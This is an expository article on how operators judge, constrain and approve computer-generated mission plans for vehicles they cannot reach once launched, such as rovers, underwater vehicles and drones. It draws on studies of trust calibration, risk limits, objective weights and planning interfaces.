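# Operator Trust in AI-Generated Mission Plans Before Autonomous Operation

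## What an operator decides before a vehicle acts alone

A mission plan is the route, tasks, timing and limits that people give a vehicle before it acts. Mars rovers, underwater survey vehicles, drones and spacecraft all use such plans, and software increasingly drafts them. This software is the planner, whether it uses search, numerical optimisation or a language model. The operator is the person who prepares, judges and approves the plan, and approval means deciding to let it run. One person may do all of this in a small drone team, while several may share the work at a research institute.

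For some vehicles, approving the plan is the last decision anyone makes until the mission is over. The operator has to judge the plan from its contents and any accompanying forecasts, explanations and checks, because there are no results yet and nobody will be able to correct the vehicle in time. Researchers study which tools improve that judgment, and whether operators who feel more confident after using them have good reason to.

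### Why some plans need judging in advance

Distance is the most obvious reason to settle a plan before a vehicle acts alone. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so the rover has already acted on one instruction by the time the next arrives. Pictures from the rover are delayed too, so a driver on Earth who spots a bad rock is looking at an old scene, and an order to stop takes another twenty minutes to arrive. Engineers therefore plan the whole drive beforehand and send it through NASA's Deep Space Network for the rover to execute. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how they did this in December 2025 with two routes planned by generative AI, after testing the commands on a virtual replica of the rover.

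Water cuts people off at much shorter range. Johnson (2011), in *The Design and Implementation of a System for the Automatic Generation*, wrote about autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), robots that swim without a cable. Their links to the surface are slow and carry very little. Operator and vehicle can exchange large amounts of data only before and after the mission, and in between the operator may learn little more than the vehicle's position. Most of the major decisions therefore fall before launch. Ran, an AUV that the University of Gothenburg used under Antarctic ice, gives an idea of the scale: University of Gothenburg's *Ran* lists an acoustic range of 2–3 km between ship and vehicle, and dives of up to 300 km and 36 hours. In early 2024 Ran failed to surface at its meeting point, and the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration reported that searches with acoustic instruments,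 a helicopter and drones found nothing. (The university dates the loss to January, the collaboration to the first weekend of February.)

Johnson saw less of a problem for aircraft and ground vehicles. Their radio links let a person steer, or at least watch live sensor data and react, but jamming takes that away. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* describes battlefields where an enemy can block or exploit any link to outside computers, so a drone must rely on the models it carries. Models small enough to carry have narrower abilities. In Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*, an engineer at the US Naval Air Warfare Center expects an adversary at sea to target satellite navigation first.

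A specialist interviewed for *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, said the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone searches by itself once contact is lost. He warned that an error during a solo flight of, say, 200 km could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians. The only limits in force during that flight are those the operator set before contact was lost.

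### From stated aims to a running vehicle

An operator starts with aims, which a planner needs in a form it can compute with. Johnson describes the classical method, which comes from a system called STRIPS. The planner receives a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions, each with the conditions that must hold before it and those that will hold after it. It looks for an action that produces the goal, then for actions that produce the conditions that action requires, and so on back to the starting state. For the goal "seabed mapped", it picks "survey", which requires "vehicle at site". It then picks "transit", which produces that condition and requires a charged battery.

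In PDDL, the standard planning language, a simple request that blocks in the same tower always share a colour takes several lines of nested logic. Johnson doubts that someone without a background in planning, logic or programming could follow it. A language model lets the operator make the request in plain English, but the resulting plan can still fit the operator's wording without doing what the operator meant.

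Planning tools take the operator's input at different points. With a constraint-setting interface, the operator states goals, limits or priorities, and the software finds a plan that fits them. Some of these are hard constraints, which every acceptable plan must meet, and others are objective weights, numbers that set how much each aim counts relative to the others. With a suggestion interface, the software proposes plans or changes, and the operator accepts, edits or rejects them.

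According to *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (2024), most research on underwater mission planning looks for the best average result in time or energy, but a plan with a good average may still have a poor chance of achieving it. The paper's alternative is to generate several candidate plans with different degrees of caution, run each in a realistic underwater simulation, and choose among them using several measures of risk. Johnson notes that a direct test, real or simulated, is often the main way to validate a plan, and that people then make corrections in the original specification.

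The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton had a written procedure for approving missions. In January 2009 it sent Autosub3, a 6.7-metre AUV, beneath the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. People planned these missions, so the case is not evidence about AI planners, but the centre faced the same kind of decision: whether to run a plan with no way of reaching the vehicle under the ice. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) sets out the steps. First, the "responsible owner" names an acceptable probability of losing the vehicle. This person is the chief financial officer at a commercial operator and typically the director at a shared research facility (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008, *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*). Scientists then list the missions they want, with distances and type of water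 or ice, and engineers calculate the probability of loss. The missions go ahead if that probability is below the owner's figure. Otherwise, scientists and engineers look for ways to reduce the risk, and in the worst case drop the missions.

On the first pass every set of missions failed the test.

| Set of missions | Loss the owner would accept | First estimate, optimistic to pessimistic experts | Monitored stretch needed |
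|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice before the glacier | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Desired, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Desired, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The engineers had redesigned an actuator that had failed on an earlier mission, so they took its faults out of the calculation. They also counted on a run of short missions without faults. The rest of the reduction came from the step in the last column, which was to run the vehicle for a set distance where the ship could still recover it before sending it under the ice. This meant the riskiest part of the mission would be supervised. On the optimistic experts' figures, the chance of survival under an ice shelf drops by about 0.10 over the first 30 km and by only about 0.02 over the next 70. A vehicle that has safely completed its first 30 km therefore has a chance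 of 0.88/0.90, or roughly 98%, of surviving the next 70.

Those figures are less certain than they look. No large record of such missions existed, so the engineers asked specialists from outside the centre how likely each known fault was to lead to the loss of the vehicle. Eight of them judged the same faults, and their average probabilities of loss under an ice shelf ranged from 7% to 39%. An owner who sets a limit of 10% is therefore comparing it with an estimate that depends a good deal on which specialists the engineers asked.

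The hardest decision made under this procedure came midway through the campaign. On its fourth mission under the ice, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 km in and came back damaged. It had also found an unknown ridge about 300 m high, and the lead scientist asked for two more missions to study it. Three of the centre's own experts put the chance of losing the vehicle to a fault like the collision at 58%. The engineers added that to the model and estimated the risk of loss at about 5% for each new mission, or 9% for the pair, with 48 km of monitoring. The director approved, and after a test dive both missions succeeded. Brito and Griffiths fairly present this as a reasoned decision, but two safe returns are weak evidence for the 9% estimate, because even a 30% risk would have given the vehicle a 70% chance of surviving both.

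### Approving a plan and supervising a vehicle

Much of the research on trust in machines concerns people who can still step in. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a crew aboard an aircraft that can fly itself. As they watch the aircraft, both their trust in it and the amount of trust they require change, and they take over when they require more trust than they have. They require very little while the aircraft taxis at low speed on fixed routes, but steadily more during the take-off roll, because risk and workload increase. Even a test pilot's impatience could change how much trust was required. The engineers had not designed these flights as a study of trust and inferred all of this afterwards, so their trust curves are more a description than a measurement. They still show that supervision is a long series of small decisions, each made with fresh evidence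 from the machine's behaviour.

An operator who approves a plan for an unreachable vehicle makes a single decision about the whole series of actions. That decision covers both the "taxi" and the "take-off", and the operator has to base it on predictions.

This is why a result from supervised work may not carry over to approving a plan in advance. Suppose a new display leads a crew to let the automation act more often, and performance improves. Part of the improvement may come from the crew catching the occasional bad action in time. Someone using the same display to approve a mission under ice would also be more willing to accept what the automation proposes, but could not step in to catch a bad action. Conversely, a tool that proved useless in the cockpit might be useful at the planning desk, because a supervisor may have only seconds to read an explanation, whereas someone approving a plan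 may have days, a simulator, and colleagues to argue with.

In January 2026 a small Swedish drone found, ranked and struck a target on a test range by itself, using software meant for flights without a data link. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people set the parameters and pressed the start button, and the drone stayed connected throughout, with a pilot on standby who never intervened. Whoever approved that flight therefore gave up less control than if the link had been cut.

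*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025), a paper on small satellites, proposes moving gradually from supervision to approval. Operators would first approve the software's recommended actions one at a time, then in groups, and would hand over whole categories of decision as their confidence grew. The project left these phases to future work, so it is still an open question whether confidence gained on single actions is a good guide to groups of them. Johnson suggests letting operators gain experience in simulation before they risk the real vehicle. This gives them outcomes to learn from, but those outcomes show only how the planner performs in the simulator.

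### Trust, confidence and reliance

People use "trust" for several things that turn out to differ when measured. Israelsen and Ahmed's (2018) survey of how machines can influence their users' trust, *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, defines it as a psychological state in which someone considers what another party is like, then willingly depends on that party and so becomes vulnerable. For mission plans, trust is the operator's willingness to depend on the planner or its plan when something is at stake. Some of that willingness comes from the operator and has little to do with the plan. Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish a general disposition to trust machines, which forms early in life and changes slowly, from beliefs about a particular machine.

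Confidence is how sure the operator is that this plan, or their own judgment of it, is right. An operator who has found a waypoint on the wrong side of a ridge has low trust in the plan but high confidence in rejecting it, so a questionnaire has to make clear whether each question is about trust in the plan or confidence in the operator's own judgment.

Reliance is what the operator does. Israelsen and Ahmed list accepting a plan, asking for a new one, and switching the autonomy off to drive by hand. On the missions discussed here, the operator can't switch to manual driving after launch. Israelsen and Ahmed also adopt the older terms misuse, for relying on a machine too much, and disuse, for relying on it too little.

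Operators often rely on plans they trust, but trust and reliance can differ. An operator may approve a plan she doubts because the ship sails tomorrow, or reject one she trusts because she would have to answer for the loss. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match their reports. They conclude that designers should focus on behaviour, which an observer can record, rather than trust, which nobody can measure directly. This is largely persuasive, because the operator's approval sends the vehicle out. But behaviour alone does not show an operator's reasons. Someone who accepts every plan may trust the planner or may be tired, and the two call for different remedies.

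Calibrated trust is high for sound plans and low for flawed ones. Unlike these other terms, it accounts for whether the trust is deserved. To measure it, a researcher needs to know which plans are sound.

### Scoring an operator's judgment

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used most of the available measures together. Its 248 participants, recruited online, worked with a language-model assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. They were not trained operators, and no vehicle was involved. After the last task, they completed a questionnaire that used five-point scales to measure how reliable they found the assistant, how well they understood it, how they viewed its developers' intentions, and how much they trusted automation in general. They also rated their confidence and the risk they saw in each task, again out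 of five.

For calibration at the planning stage, the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about every plan: did the participant trust that executing it would give a correct outcome? They set the answer against an expert rating of the plan from 1 to 5. A plan earned a 5 only if it covered every requirement of the task with all the necessary details; one with a detail missing or wrong got a 4. The score for one plan is

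$$CT_p = \mathbb{I}(\text{trust = yes, quality = 5}) + \mathbb{I}(\text{trust = no, quality < 5})$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. Both statements cannot be true at once, so each plan yields either 1 or 0, and the average over many plans is the share that the participant judged correctly. Trusting a top-rated plan counts as correct, and so does distrusting any lesser one.

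The measure is simple and, unlike a questionnaire, checks trust against something other than the participant's own opinion. It is also strict, because a plan rated 4 counts as one to distrust, just like a plan rated 1. Yet participants had to say whether the outcome would be correct, and plans rated 3 or 4 led to a correct result 59% of the time in this experiment. Some of the trust counted as misplaced was therefore a reasonable response to a slightly flawed plan. This matters for interpreting the study's main finding on this measure, that letting people edit the plan did not improve their scores.

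An invented example shows why acceptance alone is a poor guide. Ines and Tom each review the same 20 plans, 12 sound and 8 flawed.

| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted (of 12) | 11 | 10 |
| Flawed plans accepted (of 8) | 4 | 1 |
| All plans accepted (of 20) | 15 | 11 |
| Plans judged correctly (of 20) | 15 | 17 |
| Share of accepted plans that are sound | 73% | 91% |

Ines judges 15 plans correctly, accepting 11 sound ones and rejecting 4 flawed ones. Tom judges 17 correctly, accepting 10 sound ones and rejecting 7 flawed ones. If Ines had used a new interface and Tom an old one, an experiment that recorded only acceptance would correctly report that the new interface raised reliance on the planner from 11 accepted plans to 15, but it would not show that three of the four additional plans were flawed.

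The share of correct judgments is also a flawed measure, because it depends on how many of the plans are sound. If 12 of the 20 are sound, someone who accepts them all without reading them scores 12. If 18 are sound, that person scores 18, while Tom, with the same error rates as before, would average just under 17. The better the planner, the more this score overrates people who have stopped checking. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds of error separately. Ines accepts four of the eight flawed plans and rejects one of the twelve sound ones, while Tom accepts one flawed plan and rejects two sound ones.

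The two errors also do different amounts of harm. Ines's decisions do less harm overall than Tom's only if launching a flawed plan does less than a third of the harm of rejecting a sound one. That could be true for a drone taking practice photographs over a field, but it is very hard to believe for a vehicle going under an ice shelf.

### A survey mission with three plans

Real plans are seldom so clearly sound or flawed. In a hypothetical survey mission, an underwater vehicle has to map an area of seabed, and nobody can reach the vehicle between launch and recovery. The planner offers three plans.

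| Plan | Area covered | Chance of losing the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 6% |
| B | 85% | 2% |
| C | 70% | 1% |

No plan is better than another on both coverage and risk. Going from C to B adds 15 points of coverage and one point of risk, while going from B to A adds 10 points of coverage and four of risk. An owner who would accept a 10% chance of loss, as Southampton's director did for his smallest set of missions, could approve any of them, but an owner with a limit of 5% would have to reject A, however well the planner built it. So an operator who believes every number in the table may still not know which plan to run until someone decides how to weigh the possible loss of the vehicle against the missing part of the map.

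Trust is about the separate question of whether to believe the numbers. An operator might choose B as the careful compromise, but if its true chance of loss is 8% and the figure for A is right, B maps less of the seabed than A and is also more likely to lose the vehicle.

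## Setting goals, limits and priorities for the planner

With a constraint-setting interface, the operator decides before seeing any plan how much risk to the vehicle to accept for a fuller map. The planner receives that decision as a limit or a weight, and the number may not represent the trade-off the operator intended.

### From an instruction to a planning problem

Suppose the operator of the survey vehicle wants it to map as much seabed as possible, stay out of the shipping lane, return by six o'clock and avoid foolish risks. A colleague would understand these instructions, but a planner needs a way to compute whether a given plan is allowed and how good it is.

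Mapping the seabed becomes a quantity, such as the share of the area that lies within sonar range of the route. The shipping lane becomes a polygon on the map, and the planner rejects any route with a point inside it. Returning by six becomes an upper limit on the length of the mission. Foolish risk is harder to translate, because the operator has a choice. She can set a hard constraint, say a chance of loss of at most 3%, or she can give risk an objective weight, so that a riskier plan has to make up for it with a better map. Written out, the planner looks for the plan $p$ that

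$$\text{maximises } \; w_1 f_1(p) + w_2 f_2(p) + \dots \quad \text{subject to } \; g_i(p) \le b_i \text{ for every } i$$

Each $f$ measures one aim, and the $w$ in front of it is that aim's objective weight, which is negative for something the operator wants less of. Each $g$ measures something she wants to cap, such as duration, and $b$ is the cap. Instead of choosing weights, an operator can rank the aims by priority. If the ranking is strict, the planner compares plans on the most important aim and uses the next one only to break ties.

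Soldiers can read a sketched plan of attack directly, but turning the sketch into instructions for robots currently requires expert programmers and takes minutes to hours, as Aldridge, Errico and colleagues report in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*. Much of the work on constraint-setting interfaces is meant to let operators write these instructions themselves, usually by drawing on a map.

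Planning software often converts what the operator draws into reward, the point total it tries to maximize. In Kelley and Ouimet's planner for naval search, the operator marks areas on the map, and each mark raises or lowers the reward for going there. Their paper describes a trial with human operators as future work, so it presents a design but no findings about how people use it.

Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026), in *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, did put a similar tool in front of operators. It is for drones that search for missing people in the mountains. The software divides the map into cells, 100 m across in their test, and lists the features of each one, such as trails, streams and tree cover. The operator sketches areas and attaches phrases to them ("inside", "north of"), names features that matter, and marks points to visit or avoid.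 From this the software infers how much each feature matters to the operator and works out a value for every cell. It then adds that value to the reward the search planner was already using:

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{baseline}}(s,a) + V_{\text{operator}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the drone's situation, including its location, and $a$ is the action it takes in that situation. This arrangement keeps the operator's preferences separate from the search method, so engineers can replace the planner without operators having to learn a new way of giving instructions.

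If the planner adds all rewards and penalties into one total, it may enter areas the operator meant to forbid. Suppose each cell of trail adds 2 points and each cell inside a keep-out area subtracts 5. A route that crosses two forbidden cells to reach eight more cells of trail gains 16 points and loses 10, so the planner chooses it. Raising the penalty to 9 would keep the vehicle out on this map, but on another map, a long enough trail behind the forbidden cells would outweigh the penalty. A hard constraint would keep the vehicle out however long the trail was.

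In Ray and colleagues' study, one planned route crossed a keep-out zone to follow a trail. It was based on preferences that a comparison method had inferred from routes the operator drew. On the same operator's inputs, the route planned with the researchers' own method kept to permitted trails. This is evidence from only one route, so an operator who draws a keep-out zone still needs to find out whether the planner will never enter it or will cross it when the route is otherwise better.

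### Limits and weights on the survey mission

The three survey plans offer 95% coverage at a 6% chance of loss (A), 85% at 2% (B) and 70% at 1% (C). Suppose the operator asks for the most coverage with a chance of loss of no more than 3%. The planner returns B, because A exceeds the limit and B covers more than C. With a limit of 1.5%, only C qualifies. Any limit from 2% to just under 6% gives B, so an operator who can't decide between 3% and 5% will get the same plan either way. Choosing 1.5% instead of 2%, however, reduces coverage by 15 percentage points.

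She could instead have the planner score each plan as coverage minus a weight $k$ times the chance of loss, with coverage and chance of loss in percentage points.

| $k$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 81 | 68 | A |
| 3 | 77 | 79 | 67 | B |
| 14 | 11 | 57 | 56 | B |
| 16 | −1 | 53 | 54 | C |

A and B tie when $95 - 6k = 85 - 2k$, which gives $k = 2.5$. B and C tie when $85 - 2k = 70 - k$, which gives $k = 15$. So A scores highest when $k$ is below 2.5, B when it is between 2.5 and 15, and C when it is above 15.

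Raising $k$ from 2 to 3 cuts the chance of losing the vehicle from 6% to 2%, but raising it further, from 3 to 14, changes nothing. An operator who tries 5, 8 and 12 and gets plan B each time could reasonably conclude that the setting hardly matters. She might then leave it at the default of 2 and send out a vehicle with three times the risk of loss.

Each point of risk cancels out $k$ points of coverage, so certain loss of the vehicle, which is 100 points of risk, cancels out $k$ complete maps. Setting $k$ to 2 means that losing the vehicle is as bad as failing to map two whole areas of this size, and setting it to 3 means that it is as bad as failing to map three. An owner could at least discuss the number in these terms, but few would probably feel sure whether it should be 2 or 3, and here the plan depends on which they choose.

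Mismatched units can also make the planner select the wrong plan without the operator noticing. If the operator enters $k = 10$, the planner should select B. But if it stores coverage in percent and loss as a fraction, so that 6% is 0.06, A scores 94.4, B 84.8 and C 69.9, and the planner returns A.

The tipping points also depend on the planner's estimates. If a reviewer lowered the estimated loss for A from 6% to 4%, A and B would tie at $k = 5$ instead of 2.5, and an operator who had settled on $k = 4$ would get A instead of B. The specialists who judged Autosub3's faults differed by far more than those two percentage points. A hard constraint is also sensitive to the estimates. Under the 3% limit, the operator would be left with C if the estimate for B were 3.1% instead of 2%.

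Some preferences can't be expressed as a weight. Suppose a fourth plan, D, covers 75% of the area with a 1.5% chance of loss. It is safer than B and covers more than C, so an operator might want it, and a 1.5% limit on the chance of loss would select it. But D outscores B only if $k$ is above 20, and outscores C only if $k$ is below 10, so no value of $k$ will select it. A strict order of priority is cruder still. The planner returns C if safety comes first and A if coverage comes first, but never B, which many people would choose immediately.

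The simplest remedy for most of this is for the interface to show, next to the setting, the values at which the plan changes. An operator who can see that the plan changes at 2.5 knows when she needs to think hard about the number.

### Letting operators change the objectives

An experiment at MIT tested whether people do better when they can change what the planner is optimising. Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, recruited 30 students and researchers with an average age of 21, only one of whom had served in the military. Each commanded two surveillance drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone in a simulation. They searched for moving targets, identified and tracked them, and destroyed hostile ones when the rules allowed. The planner proposed vehicle schedules, which the participants could accept,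 reject or change.

Ten participants had a planner with a fixed objective. Another ten could choose one of five aims at a time: covering area, carrying out search tasks the operator had created, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets, or saving fuel. The last ten could use checkboxes to select any combination of the five. Selected aims got a weight of 1 and unselected aims 0.05, except that destroying targets got 0 when unselected, so that the planner would never schedule an attack the operator hadn't asked for. The researchers did not let people type in weights because people asked for a number tend to stay too close to whatever value they start from.

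Each participant ran two 20-minute missions, one with the same rules throughout and one with new rules every five minutes. The experiment was based on the idea that an operator should need fewer mental steps to judge a proposed plan if the planner is working toward the same goals, as Clare (2010) explains in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a master's thesis on the experiment.

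The three groups did not differ significantly in overall performance, which covered area searched, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. However, on a scale from 1 to 5, the checkbox group rated its confidence higher than the fixed-objective group did (p = 0.001) and higher than the single-aim group did (p = 0.011). It also rated its own performance higher than the other two groups rated theirs.

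Situation awareness, or how well people knew what was going on, also improved with the checkboxes, though the evidence was stronger for some comparisons than others. One measure was whether participants correctly relabelled unknown targets after receiving intelligence about them, and the checkbox group did clearly better on this than the fixed-objective group (p = 0.003). The checkbox group also did better than the single-aim group on chat questions about the mission (p = 0.013), but its lead over the fixed-objective group on those questions narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

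The participants with checkboxes felt more confident and thought they had done better, but they did not perform measurably better. Their extra confidence may have been justified, since they were more aware of the mission and a comparison with ten people per group could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. Still, a rise in confidence after operators get more control is poor evidence that the plans have improved. It is also unclear what the participants were confident in. Satisfaction with the planner's plans did not differ between groups, which suggests that the checkboxes raised participants' confidence in themselves more than in the plans.

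The single-aim group had the most mixed results. It found more targets than the others in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the top priority. But its members had to keep switching aims, an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for the checkbox group. Three of them destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suspect that so much switching made mistakes more likely, but they could not rule out too little training or a badly designed interface.

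Those three errors are a good argument for hard constraints. The operator received the ban on destroying targets as a chat message, but nobody entered it into the planner. The planner was designed to send the armed drone after a target only if the operator had selected destroying targets as an aim, and every launch needed the operator's approval. A constraint that blocked attacks until minute ten would have prevented all three errors, however many times the operator had switched aims.

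The checkboxes could not express the order of priorities in the rules either. From minute ten, the rules for the changing mission ranked tracking targets first, saving fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. Ticking all three boxes gave these goals equal weight, while ticking only the first cut the weight on fuel to a twentieth of that on tracking and removed attacks altogether. As a next step, Clare and colleagues propose letting operators rank the goals or set each to high, medium or low.

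All of this took place during missions, so participants could change their minds as the vehicles responded. An earlier study by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, is closer to approving a plan in advance. Participants took up to 15 minutes to prepare missions for several drones, and some interfaces let them adjust the weights on five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of missiles used. They trusted the planner's solution more when they could adjust the weights. They gave the highest rating to the interface with the most control over the weights, but the best plans came from an interface that did not let them adjust the weights at all.

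"Best" here meant high target value and short mission time, as the instructions had asked. Participants explained afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors, and had set their own tolerance for risk. Their plans may have been worse, or they may have been good by a standard the researchers weren't scoring. Six participants are too few to tell which. Any experiment on whether adjustable weights improve a plan will face the same difficulty, because the researchers have to decide whose weights to score it with.

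### Drawing lines instead of placing waypoints

Most operators are not used to working with weights. Clare and colleagues cite earlier work in which people planning drone routes thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimisation. The U.S. Military Academy at West Point has tried letting operators use symbols they already know, such as the phase line, a line on a military map that coordinates units in space and time. A unit moves up to the line, reports, and waits for permission to go on.

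In the pilot study by Aldridge and colleagues, 22 cadets, staff and faculty, aged 19 to 77, moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three phase lines. Each participant used two methods, in random order. With waypoint selection, they placed a separate waypoint for every robot at every line, 12 in all, and had to maintain the wedge themselves. With the phase-line tool, they placed one waypoint on each line before the robots set off, and the robots worked out the formation. With both methods, the researchers asked yes-or-no questions during the mission to see how much the participants were taking in.

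| | Waypoint for each robot | One waypoint per phase line |
|---|---|---|
| Formation score (of 12) | 9.45 | 12 |
| Questions answered correctly | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Time to complete | 4.05 min | 4.32 min |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Usability (0–100) | 68.9 | 69.4 |

Only the differences in formation and awareness were statistically significant. The formation result is weak evidence about the operators, because the software held the wedge in the phase-line condition and every participant automatically got full marks. The better answers on awareness are more informative, but their cause is unclear since the conditions differed in several ways. Only the phase-line condition had familiar symbols, fewer waypoints, planning in advance and automatic formation-keeping. Automatic formation-keeping might account for the whole improvement, because people who don't have to arrange four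 robots have more attention to spare. Testing a version with one waypoint per line on the old interface would help separate these explanations.

The researchers had expected a lighter workload but did not find one, perhaps because walking the robots in a straight line over flat ground was easy either way. They measured neither trust nor confidence. The lesson for mission planning is that operators could state a plan in three marks instead of twelve without losing significant time, which leaves fewer marks to get wrong. But the robots stopped at each line until someone let them continue, so the pilot study tested a planned mission with built-in supervision.

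### Limits that nobody stated, or that nothing can meet

A planner applies only the limits it has been given. If the operator of the survey vehicle forgets to mention a field of fishing nets, the planner will not penalize a route through them, and will rank that route higher if it adds a point of coverage. A person planning the same route by hand might have steered around the nets without thinking to write down a rule.

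Ray and colleagues' study gives some idea of how much operators leave unsaid. Ten public-safety specialists, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, entered instructions for an imagined search for a missing backpacker. They then wrote down in their own words which terrain features mattered to them, and ranked them. The researchers compared each list with the one the software had inferred, counting both features and pairwise rankings. If an operator values trails and then streams, and the software infers trails, then streams, then woods, the lists share three of six items (two features and one ranking), for a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.18.

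Part of this gap arose because some participants misunderstood the question. One listed footprints, which maps don't show. Participants also often named peaks and ridges, which weren't in the software's database. When they ranked a ready-made list of features instead, the average rose to 0.43. When they chose between pairs of prepared routes, they agreed with the planner 57% of the time. Ray and colleagues call the alignment effective, largely because it equalled or beat the comparison method while needing far less input. The alignment looks modest when measured against what the operators wanted. No aircraft flew, so nobody knows whether the mismatches would have mattered in a real search.

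The participants also expressed the same order in different ways. When told to search the southern valley, some marked the northern valley as a no-fly zone, some asked the drone to go inside the southern one, and one asked it not to go inside the northern one. The software treated these inputs equally, so an input meant as a ban may have had no more effect than one meant as a preference. Two participants found the choice of methods confusing. The tool scored 73 out of 100 for usability, above the average of about 68. Of the ten statements used to calculate that score, "I felt very confident using the system" scored worst. Most participants had used the tool for less than an hour.

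The software displayed its interpretation, which seems to have helped. Operators could look at the map of inferred values and, if it wasn't what they meant, add or change an instruction. One operator went through 17 rounds of this before accepting the result, and said afterwards that they might do it again. That's a lot of rounds for an urgent search, but reasonable when the vehicle doesn't leave until next week.

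Sometimes the operator states all her requirements, but the limits can't all be met together. If she requires at least 90% coverage and at most a 3% chance of loss, none of the three survey plans meets both limits. If the planner reports only that no plan exists, she has to guess which limit to relax. It would be more useful to tell her that accepting 85% coverage makes plan B possible, and that accepting a 6% chance of loss makes plan A possible.

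An astronaut on the International Space Station tried to clear a complicated series of violated constraints from one day's schedule in Playbook, NASA's tool for scheduling crew activities, but could not (Zheng, Shelat and Marquez, 2023, *Facilitating Crew-Computer Collaboration During Mixed-Initiative Space Mission Planning*). She said one reason was that she didn't understand why the constraints were there. At the time, Playbook did not give the details of a constraint. This is one person's experience, but it led to a laboratory study, which suggested that a tool needs to identify and explain each violation clearly.

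Playbook now marks violations in red, describes each one in simple language, and shades the times when an activity can't take place. It also suggests repairs where it can, and applies them only if the user accepts. Crews on simulated missions on Earth used improved versions to produce schedules free of violations with very little training. Zheng and colleagues were still testing how much each feature contributes to this.

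When no plan satisfies every constraint, another option is to let the operator knowingly break a limit. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network that still recommended plans in this situation and left the user to choose the best one and repair it. That suits a communications schedule, where a violation may mean a delayed contact. It is dangerous for a vehicle that operators cannot reach, because the limit on risk is usually the easiest to relax, and nothing physical prevents someone from raising it from 3% to 6% on the afternoon before launch. Under the Southampton procedure, the owner named an acceptable risk before the engineers calculated the actual risk, which makes it harder to adjust the limit to suit the plan.

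### What a limit guarantees

Limits keep the operator in charge of a process she can't follow in detail. A planner may compare thousands of routes, more than anyone will read, but a keep-out area applies to all of them. Limits also let the operator add knowledge that the software doesn't have. In Ray and colleagues' scenario, the missing man had recently been through a breakup, which experienced rescuers would take as a reason to look more closely at the cliffs. Ray and colleagues argue that a generative model given all of this information would still need a competent operator to review its plan, and that it is better to include the operator's judgment from the start. Zheng and colleagues add that leaving the final scheduling decision to the user helps preserve a sense of control.

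A limit guarantees only what the operator stated, and only as the planner computes it. A 3% limit on loss ensures only that the planner's estimate of loss is no higher than 3%. A keep-out polygon ensures that the planned route avoids the polygon, but a current may still carry the vehicle into it unless an onboard system enforces the limit during the mission. Model checking, which proves that a plan obeys a rule within a model, can confirm that the planner respected the operator's limits but not that the operator chose the right ones.

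A planner that maximises coverage will take as much risk as the limit allows if that lets it cover more of the map. With a 6% limit, it returns plan A, whose estimated risk is exactly 6%, so the true risk is over the limit if the estimate is even slightly low. The planner can also sacrifice anything the operator cares about but didn't mention. The MIT participant who said of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things", was using the checkbox version, which gave participants the most control over its aims.

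On balance, the reply narrows the case for constraints but doesn't defeat it. A hard constraint suits anything the operator would refuse regardless of the benefit, provided that she can state it in terms the planner can compute and leaves a margin for error in the estimate. Weights are better for trade-offs, as long as she can see at what values they change the plan. She still has to check the finished plan for anything she forgot to mention. Having set the limits herself could make that harder, because the plan already satisfies everything she asked for. None of the experiments described here gave operators a bad plan that met every stated limit, so they don't show how many people would have noticed.

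## Choosing among plans that the software suggests

With a suggestion interface, the operator of the survey vehicle can see that a finished route runs through fishing nets and reject it, even if she never thought to write a rule about nets. But she can only judge the plans she sees, and the planner may have already discarded thousands of others.

### One recommended plan

When the planner recommends a single plan, it scores the candidates and displays only the best one. The operator sees a route and a few figures, but not how close the second-best plan's score was. With an objective weight of 2 on risk, survey plan A scores only two points better than plan B, but the display would look the same if the difference were 50 points.

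The score may also leave out something that matters. In *Presentation of Autonomy-Generated Plans*, Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) gave participants a limited time to score as many points as they could on a series of mission tasks. Each task came with eight possible plans, which differed in points, time, fuel and chance of detection. One display showed only the plan with the most points, another the four plans with the most points, a third the four plans that were each best on one measure, and the last all eight. The single-plan display was significantly less effective than the others, in both objective results and participants' reports.

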